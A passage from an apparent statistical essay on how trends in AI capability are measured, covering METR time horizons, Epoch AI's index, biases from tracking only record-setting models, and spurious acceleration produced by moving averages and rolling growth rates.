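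To check the curves, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted each model to the rest and scored its predictions for the missing families. Four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks gave 12 comparisons, and both spline models did better than the straight line in all of them. For most individual AI models, though, the difference could not be distinguished from zero.

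The resulting curve contains the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes described earlier. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The size of the burst that such a stretch can cause follows from the formula. A model's horizon is the task length at which α equals β × f(log h), so

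growth in log h = growth in α / (β × slope of f)

If the slope of f falls to a quarter of its usual value, the horizon grows four times as fast, even though ability grows at the same rate.

However, this effect shouldn't much affect METR's published horizons, because METR's formula holds the slope of f constant. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α and compared them with METR's horizons for frontier models. The two series matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than METR's horizons matched the spline-based ones. The METR chart may therefore be tracking ability rather than time horizon.

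That makes the flat range an unlikely cause of a large bend in METR's chart. If one series rose steadily and another doubled its slope halfway along, their R² would be about 0.97, well below the observed 0.996. The slopes could still diverge by around 30% at the observed R², so a modest distortion is possible.

### Where the short tasks meet the long ones

Lewis makes a separate argument based on how METR assembled its task set. The 228 tasks come from three collections: SWAA has 66 tasks that take a person seconds, HCAST has 157 longer ones, and RE-Bench has five research-engineering projects. Lewis observes that the share of tasks that frontier models solve starts to rise faster once it passes about 25%, close to the point where no SWAA tasks are left to solve.

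He suggests that HCAST tasks have higher discrimination because a long task is like a chain of small ones, which magnifies small differences in reliability. METR's formula gives each model a single steepness for all tasks, so the curve is a compromise between the two collections.

As with the ECI, a difference in discrimination doesn't bend the trend by itself. A steeper curve still crosses 50% at the same task length if the formula accounts for the change in steepness. The problem comes from fitting one curve to both collections. Suppose success on short tasks depends half as strongly on ability as success on long ones, and an analyst fits a single curve to a model's results at two lengths, 7.5 seconds and 128 minutes.

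| True horizon | Fitted horizon | Growth in fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | |
| 8 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 3.4-fold |
| 32 minutes | 12.7 minutes | 5.2-fold |
| 128 minutes | 128 minutes | 10-fold |

The true horizon quadruples every time, while the fitted one appears to accelerate. This example exaggerates the problem because real curves are also fitted to results near the crossing point. But it shows that Lewis's mechanism could keep working long after models pass the join.

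METR found that dropping the SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%. Even if errors of that size had lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised Opus 4.5's, they would account for only about 0.3 of the 6.5 doublings between the two models. The join between SWAA and HCAST therefore can't explain much of the growth since 2023.

The timing also doesn't fit well with the join causing the bend. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, longer than the SWAA tasks, but horizons barely grew for another year. If the join were the cause, growth should have picked up as models moved into the HCAST tasks, unless their real ability happened to stall at the same time.

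Lewis also thinks his account explains an odd result in METR's March analysis, where counting Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9. But that change applied to all tasks under 15 minutes, including many from HCAST. Since removing SWAA entirely has so little effect, the result probably comes mostly from the HCAST tasks.

His argument remains stronger for the period before GPT-4, when horizons depended almost entirely on SWAA. If the short tasks understate early growth, the later trend looks faster by comparison. Fitting a separate discrimination parameter for each task collection would test this directly. METR listed task-specific discrimination as one of the reasonable changes its March analysis did not try.

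### Growth above 30 minutes

If the flat range had caused the speed-up, horizons should have grown quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and then slowed again. METR's figures allow a rough check. Each doubling time below comes from two models, so an unusual result for one can shift it considerably.

| Stretch | Version 1.0 horizons | Doubling time | Version 1.1 horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
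| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5.4 to 9.2 min | 18 months | 3.5 to 5–6 min | 18–27 months |
| GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 9.2 to 56 min | 110 days | 5–6 to 60 min | 80–86 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 56 to 289 min | 115 days | 60 to 320 min | 113 days |

Horizons stayed in the lower part of the flat range for more than a year and then crossed the rest of it in about nine months. After that, growth slowed somewhat in version 1.1, as the flat-range explanation predicts, but hardly at all in version 1.0.

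Neither version shows a return to the earlier pace. METR's Kwa has remarked that it makes little difference to the trend whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3. From GPT-2's release in February 2019 to GPT-4, the doubling time is 171 days if GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds and 243 days if it was 3. Both are well above 113 days, and still above the 130 days that result from applying the full 20% correction to Opus 4.5.

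An earlier calculation is also evidence against the flat-range explanation. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025, using version 1.0. Frontier models' time horizons were above 30 minutes throughout the 2025 period. His 2024 doubling time is longer than the table's because it covers the whole year, including the months before GPT-4o, so the estimate is sensitive to the starting date.

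Claude Opus 4.6 extends the test to February 2026, but its time horizon is much less certain. METR's corrected estimate was just under 12 hours, and the March analysis found two reasons it might be too high.

A handful of tasks had a large influence on METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate by 40%, mainly because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one RE-Bench project where Opus 4.5 never had, and on three others the success rate rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and reflect a real strength in optimisation problems, which matters a lot in five projects.

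Errors in the task lengths can also affect the trend. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded. METR simulated adding more error and extrapolated backwards to estimate the time horizons that error-free lengths would give, but it warns that this method is very uncertain. The adjustment made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

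| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 97 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 118 days |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min | 143 days |

The doubling times assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon stays at 60 minutes, which is roughly right because both changes affect older models much less. Even the longest of the four doubling times is shorter than the trend's 196 days. The flat range may have added to the burst in 2024, but something else must explain the growth that followed. A real acceleration would explain it, though a systematic error in the longest tasks could also contribute.

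Most long tasks have no human timings, so METR's staff estimate how long they take. Kwa credits his METR colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that the measured acceleration in 2025 could be wrong if those estimates are consistently too high or too low. Version 1.1 made METR more dependent on them. The number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but the number with timings from people who completed them fell from 6 to 5.

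If the estimates for long tasks were all twice as high as they should be, Opus 4.6's horizon would be one doubling too high. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so a trend across the whole range would change by less than a tenth. But the measured growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 is only 3.6 doublings. Removing one would cut that growth by more than a quarter and lengthen the doubling time from 97 days to 134. This is why Kwa still stands by the long-run slope but treats recent changes with more caution.

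### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks that it mostly passes. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has few results showing where its success rate falls, so the estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty for a while. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 within days of the new version, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded set as nearly saturated.

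In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and counts only five tasks above the level that METR could measure. METR issued its warning about readings above 16 hours in May, when it added this result to its chart.

A result this imprecise provides almost no evidence about whether growth has sped up. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Four months later, the expected horizon would be about 10 hours with a doubling time of 131 days and about 14 hours with one of 89 days, and both values are inside the interval.

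The ceiling can also create a false slowdown. If an analyst plots "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16, the trend line will be too low whenever the true value is higher, and plotting more models at the same limit would make progress appear to stop. Leaving these models out avoids this error, but the trend then ends in early 2026 and can't show any later change.

Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. In a discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter estimated that the existing, incomplete set of human timings had taken several researcher-years. The commenter argued that tasks would become exponentially harder to build and time as they got longer, and also less valid, because few jobs of 16 hours or more are fully self-contained. At some point, the measure may no longer be worth maintaining in its original form.

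METR extended its task set with the longer, more open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. Comparing the results with the version 1.1 trend requires models that both task sets can measure well, which excludes models with time horizons above 16 hours on the older set.

Some of the new tasks are not scored automatically. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have still reached METR's grade of "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show improvement but don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to stay difficult to establish.

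## Tracking only record-setting models

METR and Epoch AI both fit their main trend lines to a frontier series of record-setting models. The series' height on any date is the running maximum, the best score so far. If five models score 100, 104, 102, 107 and 105 in order of release, the running maximum is 100, 104, 104, 107 and 107, and the frontier series contains only the models that scored 100, 104 and 107.

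Questions about risk and forecasting often concern the most capable system available, so it makes sense to track the best model. Developers also release many small, cheap models, so a trend line through every release would partly reflect the mix of large and small models. For example, in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant scores 18 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out 12 days earlier. However, tracking only the highest score favors models that were lucky as well as models that are more capable.

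### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose several models have the same ability, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The highest score will overestimate that ability on average, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of models.

| Models of equal ability | Expected excess of the highest score, in standard deviations | With an error of 3 index points |
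|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

A standard error of 3 points is realistic for older models. GPT-4's 90% interval in the September data runs from 120.78 to 130.06, which implies a standard error of about 2.8. With an error of 3, a rise from 10 to 100 releases a year lifts the year's best score by about 3 points even if the models are no better. This gain happens only once, so if releases took two years to rise that much, it would add 1.5 points a year over those years, less than a fifth of the difference between Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year.

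Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, studied this bias in business decisions, where a manager picks the project with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed. The bias shrinks when the options differ in true value. Their 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error, gives figures for choosing the best of three options. On average, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. Luck therefore plays little part in making a model the record-holder when it is far ahead of its rivals.

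The number of close rivals matters more than the number of releases, and it has grown much more. Epoch AI's table lists 50 models from 2023 and 58 from the first seven and a half months of 2026. Between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, only one release, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, came within 3 points of the standing record. In the 2026 period, eleven releases came that close or set a new record.

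Errors that models share reduce the bias, because a benchmark that inflates every model's score equally doesn't help one overtake another. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the excess for ten models falls from 1.54 to 1.09. Models in the ECI are often evaluated on the same benchmarks, so assuming independent errors probably overstates the bias there.

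If the rate of releases, the size of measurement errors and the pace of progress all stay constant, the running maximum settles at a fixed distance above the true trend, so its slope is correct. The slope is wrong when one of these changes, or at the start of a series, when there have been few models and so few chances for a lucky high score.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measures the bias on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the benchmark's 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, a score the paper estimates is 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points, so many individual records are weak evidence of improvement. The year's total gain is more reliable, because the best scores at the start and end of the year are both inflated and most of the inflation cancels out in the difference.

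### Selection before a score reaches the chart

A model's score is often already the best of several results before it is compared with the record. The ECI, for example, uses each model's best-scoring effort setting. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it selects the best result separately for each benchmark, and also across the companies that host the model. Combining many benchmarks doesn't cancel the resulting bias, because the bias is upward on every benchmark. But when higher effort helps, as it usually does, the best result mostly reflects a better setting.

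*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) tested eight settings of one small language model. When all eight answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the highest score overstated the best setting's true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. When each setting answered its own eight questions instead, the overstatement was 18.9 points. Each score then rested on fewer questions, and an easy or hard set no longer raised or lowered all eight scores together.

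Developers can also choose which results become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar risk in the scores that developers report for the ECI, and reduces it by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

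The size of the errors also changes over time. Epoch AI's table implies standard errors of about 2.8 points for GPT-4, 0.7 for GPT-5.1 and 2.0 for Claude Fable 5. With ten equally able, independent contenders, the highest score would exceed their true ability by an average of 4.3 points at the first error size, 1.1 at the second and 3.0 at the third. A frontier series would therefore understate progress while errors shrink and overstate it while they grow. The actual effect is probably smaller, because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at exactly 150. This makes scores near 150 look precise, and the newest models share some of the uncertainty about how far above it they are.

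### GPT-4's year at the top

If an early model sets a record by luck, the series excludes later models until one of them beats that record. The chart then shows a plateau, followed by what looks like a recovery.

GPT-4 may be an example of an overestimated record that made later progress look slower. In the extended data that Epoch AI used in December 2025, it scored 125.80 in March 2023, with an interval from 114.60 to 132.66. No model scored higher until Claude 3 Opus reached 126.57 in February 2024, so the frontier rose by 0.8 points in almost a year. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.85. If the original's true level was also 121.85, the frontier would have risen by 4.7 points over the same period.

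The September data narrow GPT-4's interval, but the plateau still depends on tenths of a point. GPT-4 scores 126.19, GPT-4 Turbo 125.98 and Claude 3 Opus 126.51. GPT-4 is also the first point in Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, so its score strongly affects the slope. The table shows that trend refitted with GPT-4 at either end of its interval and every other score unchanged. The higher GPT-4's score is, the fewer later models count as record-setting.

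| GPT-4's score | Records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | Non-reasoning slope, points a year | Reasoning slope divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120.78 | 12 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| 126.19 (as published) | 10 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 130.06 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

One model's measurement error can therefore move the apparent speed-up anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4 times. This range is somewhat exaggerated, because early models share benchmarks and their scores would tend to move together. Dropping GPT-4 gives 10.8 points a year and a speed-up of 1.3 times, but it removes the evidence that the best available model improved little for a year.

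GPT-4's record probably wasn't just luck, since it beat the previous record in the December data by 7 points and METR's time horizons also grew slowly in the following year. But METR's data contain a clearer case of an early record that didn't last. In version 1.0, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo out of the series because its horizon was about two minutes longer than theirs. When METR remeasured for version 1.1, that model's lead over the original GPT-4 fell from 60% to about 3%.

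A wrong date can keep a model from counting as a record in the same way. The December series lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.32 in May 2024, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not set a record a month later. The September table lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro separately, one from May at 127.17 and one from September at 132.69. The December series seems to have dated the September version's score four months too early.

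### What the statistics of records predict

Mathematicians have studied how often records should fall. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, starts with a series that has no trend. Each of the first n results is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/n. The expected number of records after n results is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

If 149 models came out in random order, the expected number of records would be 5.6, with a standard deviation of about 2. Epoch AI's December series had 17, too many for chance alone to explain. The choice of scale doesn't affect this test, because any conversion that preserves the ranking of the models' scores also preserves which models set records.

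Frequent records can come from better contestants or simply from more of them. Krug describes how the statistician Yang tried to explain Olympic records by population growth. If the pool of athletes grows by 8% between Games, the chance of a record levels off at 0.08/1.08, or 7.4% per Games. Actual records fell far more often, so Ballerini and Resnick added steady improvement to the model. For one convenient bell-like distribution, the chance of a record then settles at

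1 − exp(−c/b)

where c is the improvement per result and b measures the spread of results. Suppose ten models come out each year and progress over the year equals b. The formula gives 0.95 records a year. Doubling the number of releases without faster yearly progress raises this only to 0.98, while doubling the speed of progress raises it to 1.8. A count of records is thus much less sensitive to release cadence than it might seem, provided the spread stays the same and the releases are independent.

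Epoch AI's September table lists six records in 2024, seven in 2025 and four by mid-August 2026. These counts are too small to show or rule out a moderate change in speed. The spread has probably changed as well, and Krug shows that a widening spread produces extra records, while a narrowing one can eventually stop them.

Athletics also shows how old records can hide later improvement. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes that athletes set almost no records in throwing events once laboratories could detect anabolic drugs in urine. If drugs helped set the old marks, later throwers could improve for years without setting a record.

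### Epoch AI's four versions of the series

For its April 2026 study, Epoch AI prepared each capability measure in four ways.

| Version | What it contains | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records at release | Each model that beat all earlier ones | Leaves out small and outdated models | Lucky scores, and extra weight for busy periods |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | A model's measured score doesn't decide whether it counts | Companies choose the names and may save a new number for a large gain |
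| Daily maximum | The standing record on every day | Gives every month equal weight | Long flat steps |
| Daily interpolation | Straight lines between records | Removes the steps | Values between records depend on later models |

An ordinary regression counts every point equally, so a year with ten small records has ten times the weight of a year with one. The effect on a single straight line can be modest. Suppose scores rise by 1 point a year for two years and then by 3 points a year for two more. Five evenly spaced releases, one at the start and one after each year, give a slope of 2.0. With two releases in the first half and twenty in the second, the slope is 2.2. The extra points matter more when an analyst treats them as independent evidence for a bend in the trend, since several may be variants of the same model. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, for example, are 0.3 points apart in the December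 data.

A daily series fixes the weighting but makes the dataset look much larger than it is. Converting the 17 records in the December data to daily values would produce about 1,440 rows, and 352 of them would repeat GPT-4's single score, along with any error in it. A regression that treated the rows as independent would give a standard error about nine times smaller than one based on the 17 records. When Epoch AI compared curves, it partly allowed for this by testing whether its rankings held after whole blocks of days were removed.

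Carrying records forward also makes more frequent releases look like faster progress. If ability rises steadily by 12 points a year and a new record arrives once a year, the standing record is on average 6 points behind the best model that developers could have released. With monthly records, the average gap is half a point. Moving from yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the daily series by an average of 5.5 points, even though ability grows at the same rate.

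Interpolation removes that lag, but it relies on later results. The interpolated value for September 2023 depends on Claude 3 Opus, which came out five months later. This is harmless when describing the past, but in a forecasting test, the data used for the forecast must exclude any value that depends on models released after the forecast date.

Three of the four versions start from the same records, so only the named releases offer much of a check on lucky record-holders.

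### Repairing the frontier series

The most direct fix is to pick the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. When Xu and colleagues split 14 benchmarks in half this way, the leader's score on the first half was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. Their correction, which needs no new questions, cut this to 0.7. It repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of the questions, ranks the models on it, and records how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. It then scales the average excess to the size of the full benchmark. The correction accounts for luck in which questions were chosen, but it can't detect whether a developer trained on them.

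Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected before seeing it:

adjusted score = expected score + w × (measured score − expected score)

The weight w is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is how far true scores typically differ from expectation and σ is the measurement error. Suppose an analyst expects a score of 120, with a τ of 4, and a model scores 126. The adjusted score is 123.8 if the measurement error is 3 points and 125.6 if it is 1 point. The adjustment correctly lowers noisy early records the most. But if the expected scores come from a straight line, the adjustment pulls every score towards that line, which weakens the evidence for any bend in the trend.

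Following one developer's main releases avoids the contest for the record. The September data give very different histories for two companies.

| Developer | Models | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 12.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus | 11.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 13.5 |
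| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5 | 15.8 |

This fits nostalgebraist's observation that the 2024 bend came from OpenAI's results. While GPT-4 held the record, Anthropic gained about 7 points in less than eight months but did not raise the running maximum until the end. Part of that gain was catching up, which may be easier than leading, and the errors on Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus are large enough that Anthropic's true rate of improvement could plausibly have been half as high. Even so, AI development as a whole did not pause during the plateau at the frontier.

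An upper quantile, such as the score that 98% of models fall below, is another substitute for the maximum. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* to estimate what developers can achieve with a given amount of training computation. They fit the curve with a penalty of 0.98 for each point a model scores above it and 0.02 for each point a model scores below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data. Measurement error still inflates a quantile, but the inflation doesn't keep growing as more models are added.

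A quantile is also less sensitive to outliers. One small model in their data scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. With a running maximum, the 48% would have become the new frontier.

Zhang and colleagues had thousands of models, but in a list of 50 a year, the 98th percentile is nearly the maximum, and only about five models score above the 90th. A percentile also depends on which models someone chose to test. If Epoch AI added 50 more small models from 2026 to its table, the 90th percentile for that year would fall, but the running maximum would not change.

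## Moving averages, filters and rolling growth rates

Because a frontier series rises in uneven steps, analysts may want to smooth it before looking for a trend. METR and Epoch AI mostly don't, although Epoch AI's April follow-up mildly smoothed its series by filling in the days between releases. But a growth rate over the past year, or a doubling time fitted to the latest few models, also combines readings from a moving window and has many of the same faults as a smoothed chart.

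### How averaging gives noise a pattern

A k-period trailing moving average replaces each reading x with the mean of the latest k readings:

m(t) = [x(t) + x(t − 1) + … + x(t − k + 1)] / k

Suppose the readings contain only independent random errors, each with variance σ². The average has a variance of σ²/k, so a 12-month average cuts the typical error to 29% of its original size. That is the benefit. The cost is that averages close together in time share most of their readings. Two averages j periods apart have k − j readings in common, which gives them a covariance of (k − j)σ²/k². Dividing this by the variance gives their correlation:

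correlation at lag j = 1 − j/k

In a 12-month average of uncorrelated monthly errors, the correlation is 0.92 between one month and the next and 0.5 between months half a year apart. If the errors are normally distributed, the raw series crosses its mean every 2 months on average, and the smoothed series every 7.6 months. Smoothing a second time lengthens this to about 22 months. A long spell above the trend line then looks like a period of faster progress.

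Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky demonstrated it in a 1927 paper, later published in English as *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937). He took the last digits of government lottery numbers and added them up ten at a time, moving along one digit at each step. He plotted part of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two curves looked very similar. He chose which 126 terms to show and gave each curve its own vertical scale, so the resemblance illustrates the effect but doesn't test it. The formula for the correlation doesn't depend on those choices. Slutsky acknowledged similar work by the British statistician Udny Yule, who had asked in 1926 why unrelated time series so often appear to be correlated.

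As the Minneapolis Fed explains, Slutsky's work implied that the economy itself might produce business cycles by adding up random shocks, not that economists had invented the cycles by smoothing their data. In his example, a crop depends on many days of rain. AI progress may work similarly if developers keep building on past discoveries, and the resulting waves would then be real features of capability. An analyst who sees waves only after smoothing can't tell whether they are real or were created by the smoothing.

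Smoothing, like converting records to daily values, makes a dataset look larger than it is. Thirty-six months of 12-month moving averages contain roughly as much information about the average level as three independent values.

### Averages of a random walk

Averaging has a different effect on a random walk, whose shocks carry forward permanently. Its month-to-month changes are independent. But if an analyst averages the readings within each quarter, a larger-than-usual increase from one quarter to the next tends to be followed by another.

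The smallest case shows why. Take six readings, average them in pairs, and let e₂ be the shock between the first reading and the second, e₃ the next shock, and so on. The two changes in the averages are

(e₂ + 2e₃ + e₄)/2 and (e₄ + 2e₅ + e₆)/2

Both changes contain e₄, because a shock partway through a period raises only part of that period's average, and the rest of its effect appears in the next period's average. Their correlation is 1/6.

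Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages*, worked out the general result, which Hallerbach (2000), in *Cross- and Auto-Correlation Effects Arising From Averaging*, restates for d readings per period:

correlation = (d² − 1) / [2(2d² + 1)]

This gives 0.235 for five readings and 0.249 for 21, approaching 0.25 as d grows. Changes two or more periods apart remain uncorrelated.

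Suppose a capability index follows a random walk that gains 2 points a quarter on average, and its quarterly average has just risen by 6. With many readings per quarter, the expected rise in the next quarterly average is about 3 points, because 25% of the 4-point surprise carries over. Someone could mistake this carryover for momentum in AI research. The easiest remedy is to use the last reading of each quarter, which removes the correlation between successive changes but makes the results more sensitive to a lucky score.

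Ahmad and Paya (2020) derived exact formulas for averaged random walks and found that real exchange-rate data were consistent with them. Economists still sometimes overlook the effects of averaging. Crawley's *In Search of Lost Time Aggregation* (2019) corrected an influential study of how household spending responds to temporary changes in income, and one of the study's main estimates rose from 0.05 to 0.24.

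Averaging can also hide a real relationship. Hallerbach considered an analyst who compares changes in monthly average interest rates with changes in end-of-month share prices. With 21 trading days in a month, averaging only the interest rates removes almost 60% of the variation they would otherwise explain and cuts the estimated slope by more than 20%. Averaging both series in the same way leaves their correlation unchanged. Comparing a quarterly average of benchmark scores with developers' computing capacity at the end of each quarter would create the same mismatch.

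### A single jump looks like a year of acceleration

Suppose capability rises by 8 points a year, apart from a one-time gain of 6 points, perhaps from a new training method. In the table, the gain comes just after month 0, and the moving average covers the latest 12 months.

| Month | Actual score | Gain over 3 months | Moving average | Gain over 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 98 | | 94.3 | |
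| 0 | 100 | 2 | 96.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 108 | 8 | 99.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 103.3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 112 | 2 | 106.8 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 114 | 2 | 110.3 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 116 | 2 | 112.3 | 2.0 |

Each month, one more reading from after the jump enters the average and one from before it drops out. This adds half a point a month for twelve months, so the smoothed line climbs at 14 points a year and then returns to 8. The underlying trend has neither of these changes in slope. A reader would conclude that progress sped up by 75% and then slowed again a year later.

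A centred average, which uses readings from both sides of each date, shows the same rise of 14 points a year, but the rise starts about six months before the jump. An analyst could therefore credit the gain to something that happened before the jump.

By contrast, a moving average blurs a real change of pace. If the true rate goes from 8 to 16 points a year, the rate smoothed with a 12-month trailing average is 8.7 after one month, 12 after six and 16 only after twelve. On a straight trend, a trailing average of k periods lags the data by (k − 1)/2 periods. An analyst who locates the bend by extending the straight sections on either side until they meet will therefore place it that many periods late, which is five and a half months for a 12-month average.

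Moving averages for AI models often cover a fixed number of releases instead of a fixed number of months, so a change in the release schedule can look like a change in the rate of progress. Suppose capability grows steadily by 12 points a year and an analyst averages the latest five models. With a release every four months, the average is 8 months behind. If developers switch to monthly releases, the lag shrinks to 2 months over the next four releases. During those four months the smoothed line rises by 10 points, a pace of 30 points a year, although capability is still growing by 12 points a year.

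At least one public AI tracker does average results over time, though it is designed to detect faults in a product rather than measure long-run progress. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on 50 programming tasks a day and combines the results by week and by month. A change in the pass rate must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant on one day's 50 results, 4.8 points on a week's 350 and 2.3 points on a month's 1,400.

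With these thresholds, each window can miss some declines. A fault that lowers the pass rate by 14 points for two days would, on average, just exceed the daily threshold. It would lower the weekly figure by only 4 points and the monthly figure by 1, too little to pass either threshold. A permanent decline of 3 points would usually be too small to pass the daily or weekly threshold, but a rolling 28-day average would pass its threshold after about three weeks. Publishing all three windows, as this tracker does, is better than choosing one.

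### Year-on-year growth

Many people who would never smooth a chart still report growth over the past twelve months. The two are almost the same calculation, because the change in a k-period average from one period to the next is

m(t) − m(t − 1) = [x(t) − x(t − k)] / k

The slope of a 12-month moving average, expressed per year, therefore equals the year-on-year change in the original series. In the jump example, monthly reports of year-on-year growth would show 14 points twelve times in a row because of a single jump.

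Consecutive year-on-year figures share most of their data. Three years of monthly readings, counting both end points, provide 25 such figures, but only three that don't overlap. If the series is a random walk, figures j months apart have a correlation of 1 − j/12. A run of ten high growth rates can therefore be little more evidence of fast growth than a single high rate.

A temporary error distorts year-on-year growth twice. Suppose the trend is 12 points a year and one month's score is 3 points too high. Year-on-year growth is 15 points that month and 9 points a year later, when the inflated score becomes the base for comparison. Economists call this a base effect. In AI data the distortion can last longer than a month, because a lucky record stays in the running maximum until another model beats it.

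### Slopes and doubling times from the latest models

A rolling-window slope is the slope of a line fitted to the data in a window, recalculated as the window moves forward. It uses every reading in the window, not only the two at the ends, so it is usually less noisy than year-on-year growth. The next table compares the two measures, in points a year over a 12-month window, after the 6-point jump and after a lasting increase in pace from 8 to 14 points a year.

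| Months since the change | Jump: year-on-year | Jump: rolling slope | Faster pace: year-on-year | Faster pace: rolling slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 14.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| 6 | 14 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 14 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| 12 | 14 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 15 | 8 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

For the first nine months, the one-time jump looks more like acceleration than the real acceleration does. The two cases become easy to tell apart only after the window has moved past the date of the change. A chart of the individual scores would show the difference much sooner if the noise is small.

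Shortening the window makes the slope respond faster, but at a high price in precision. The standard error of a fitted slope is

σ / √[sum of (t − mean t)²]

where σ is the typical error of one reading and t its date. For n evenly spaced models over a window of length L, this is approximately σ√12 / (L√n). Halving the window halves both L and n, so the standard error grows by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. If releases have become more frequent and the shorter window still contains as many models, it only doubles.

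This affects estimates of doubling times. Suppose time horizons really double every 4 months, a new frontier model appears every 2 months, and each measurement has an independent error of half a doubling, which corresponds to METR's historical error bars of about a factor of 2 in each direction.

| Window | Models | 95% range for the estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24 | 3.8 to 4.2 months |
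| 2 years | 12 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |
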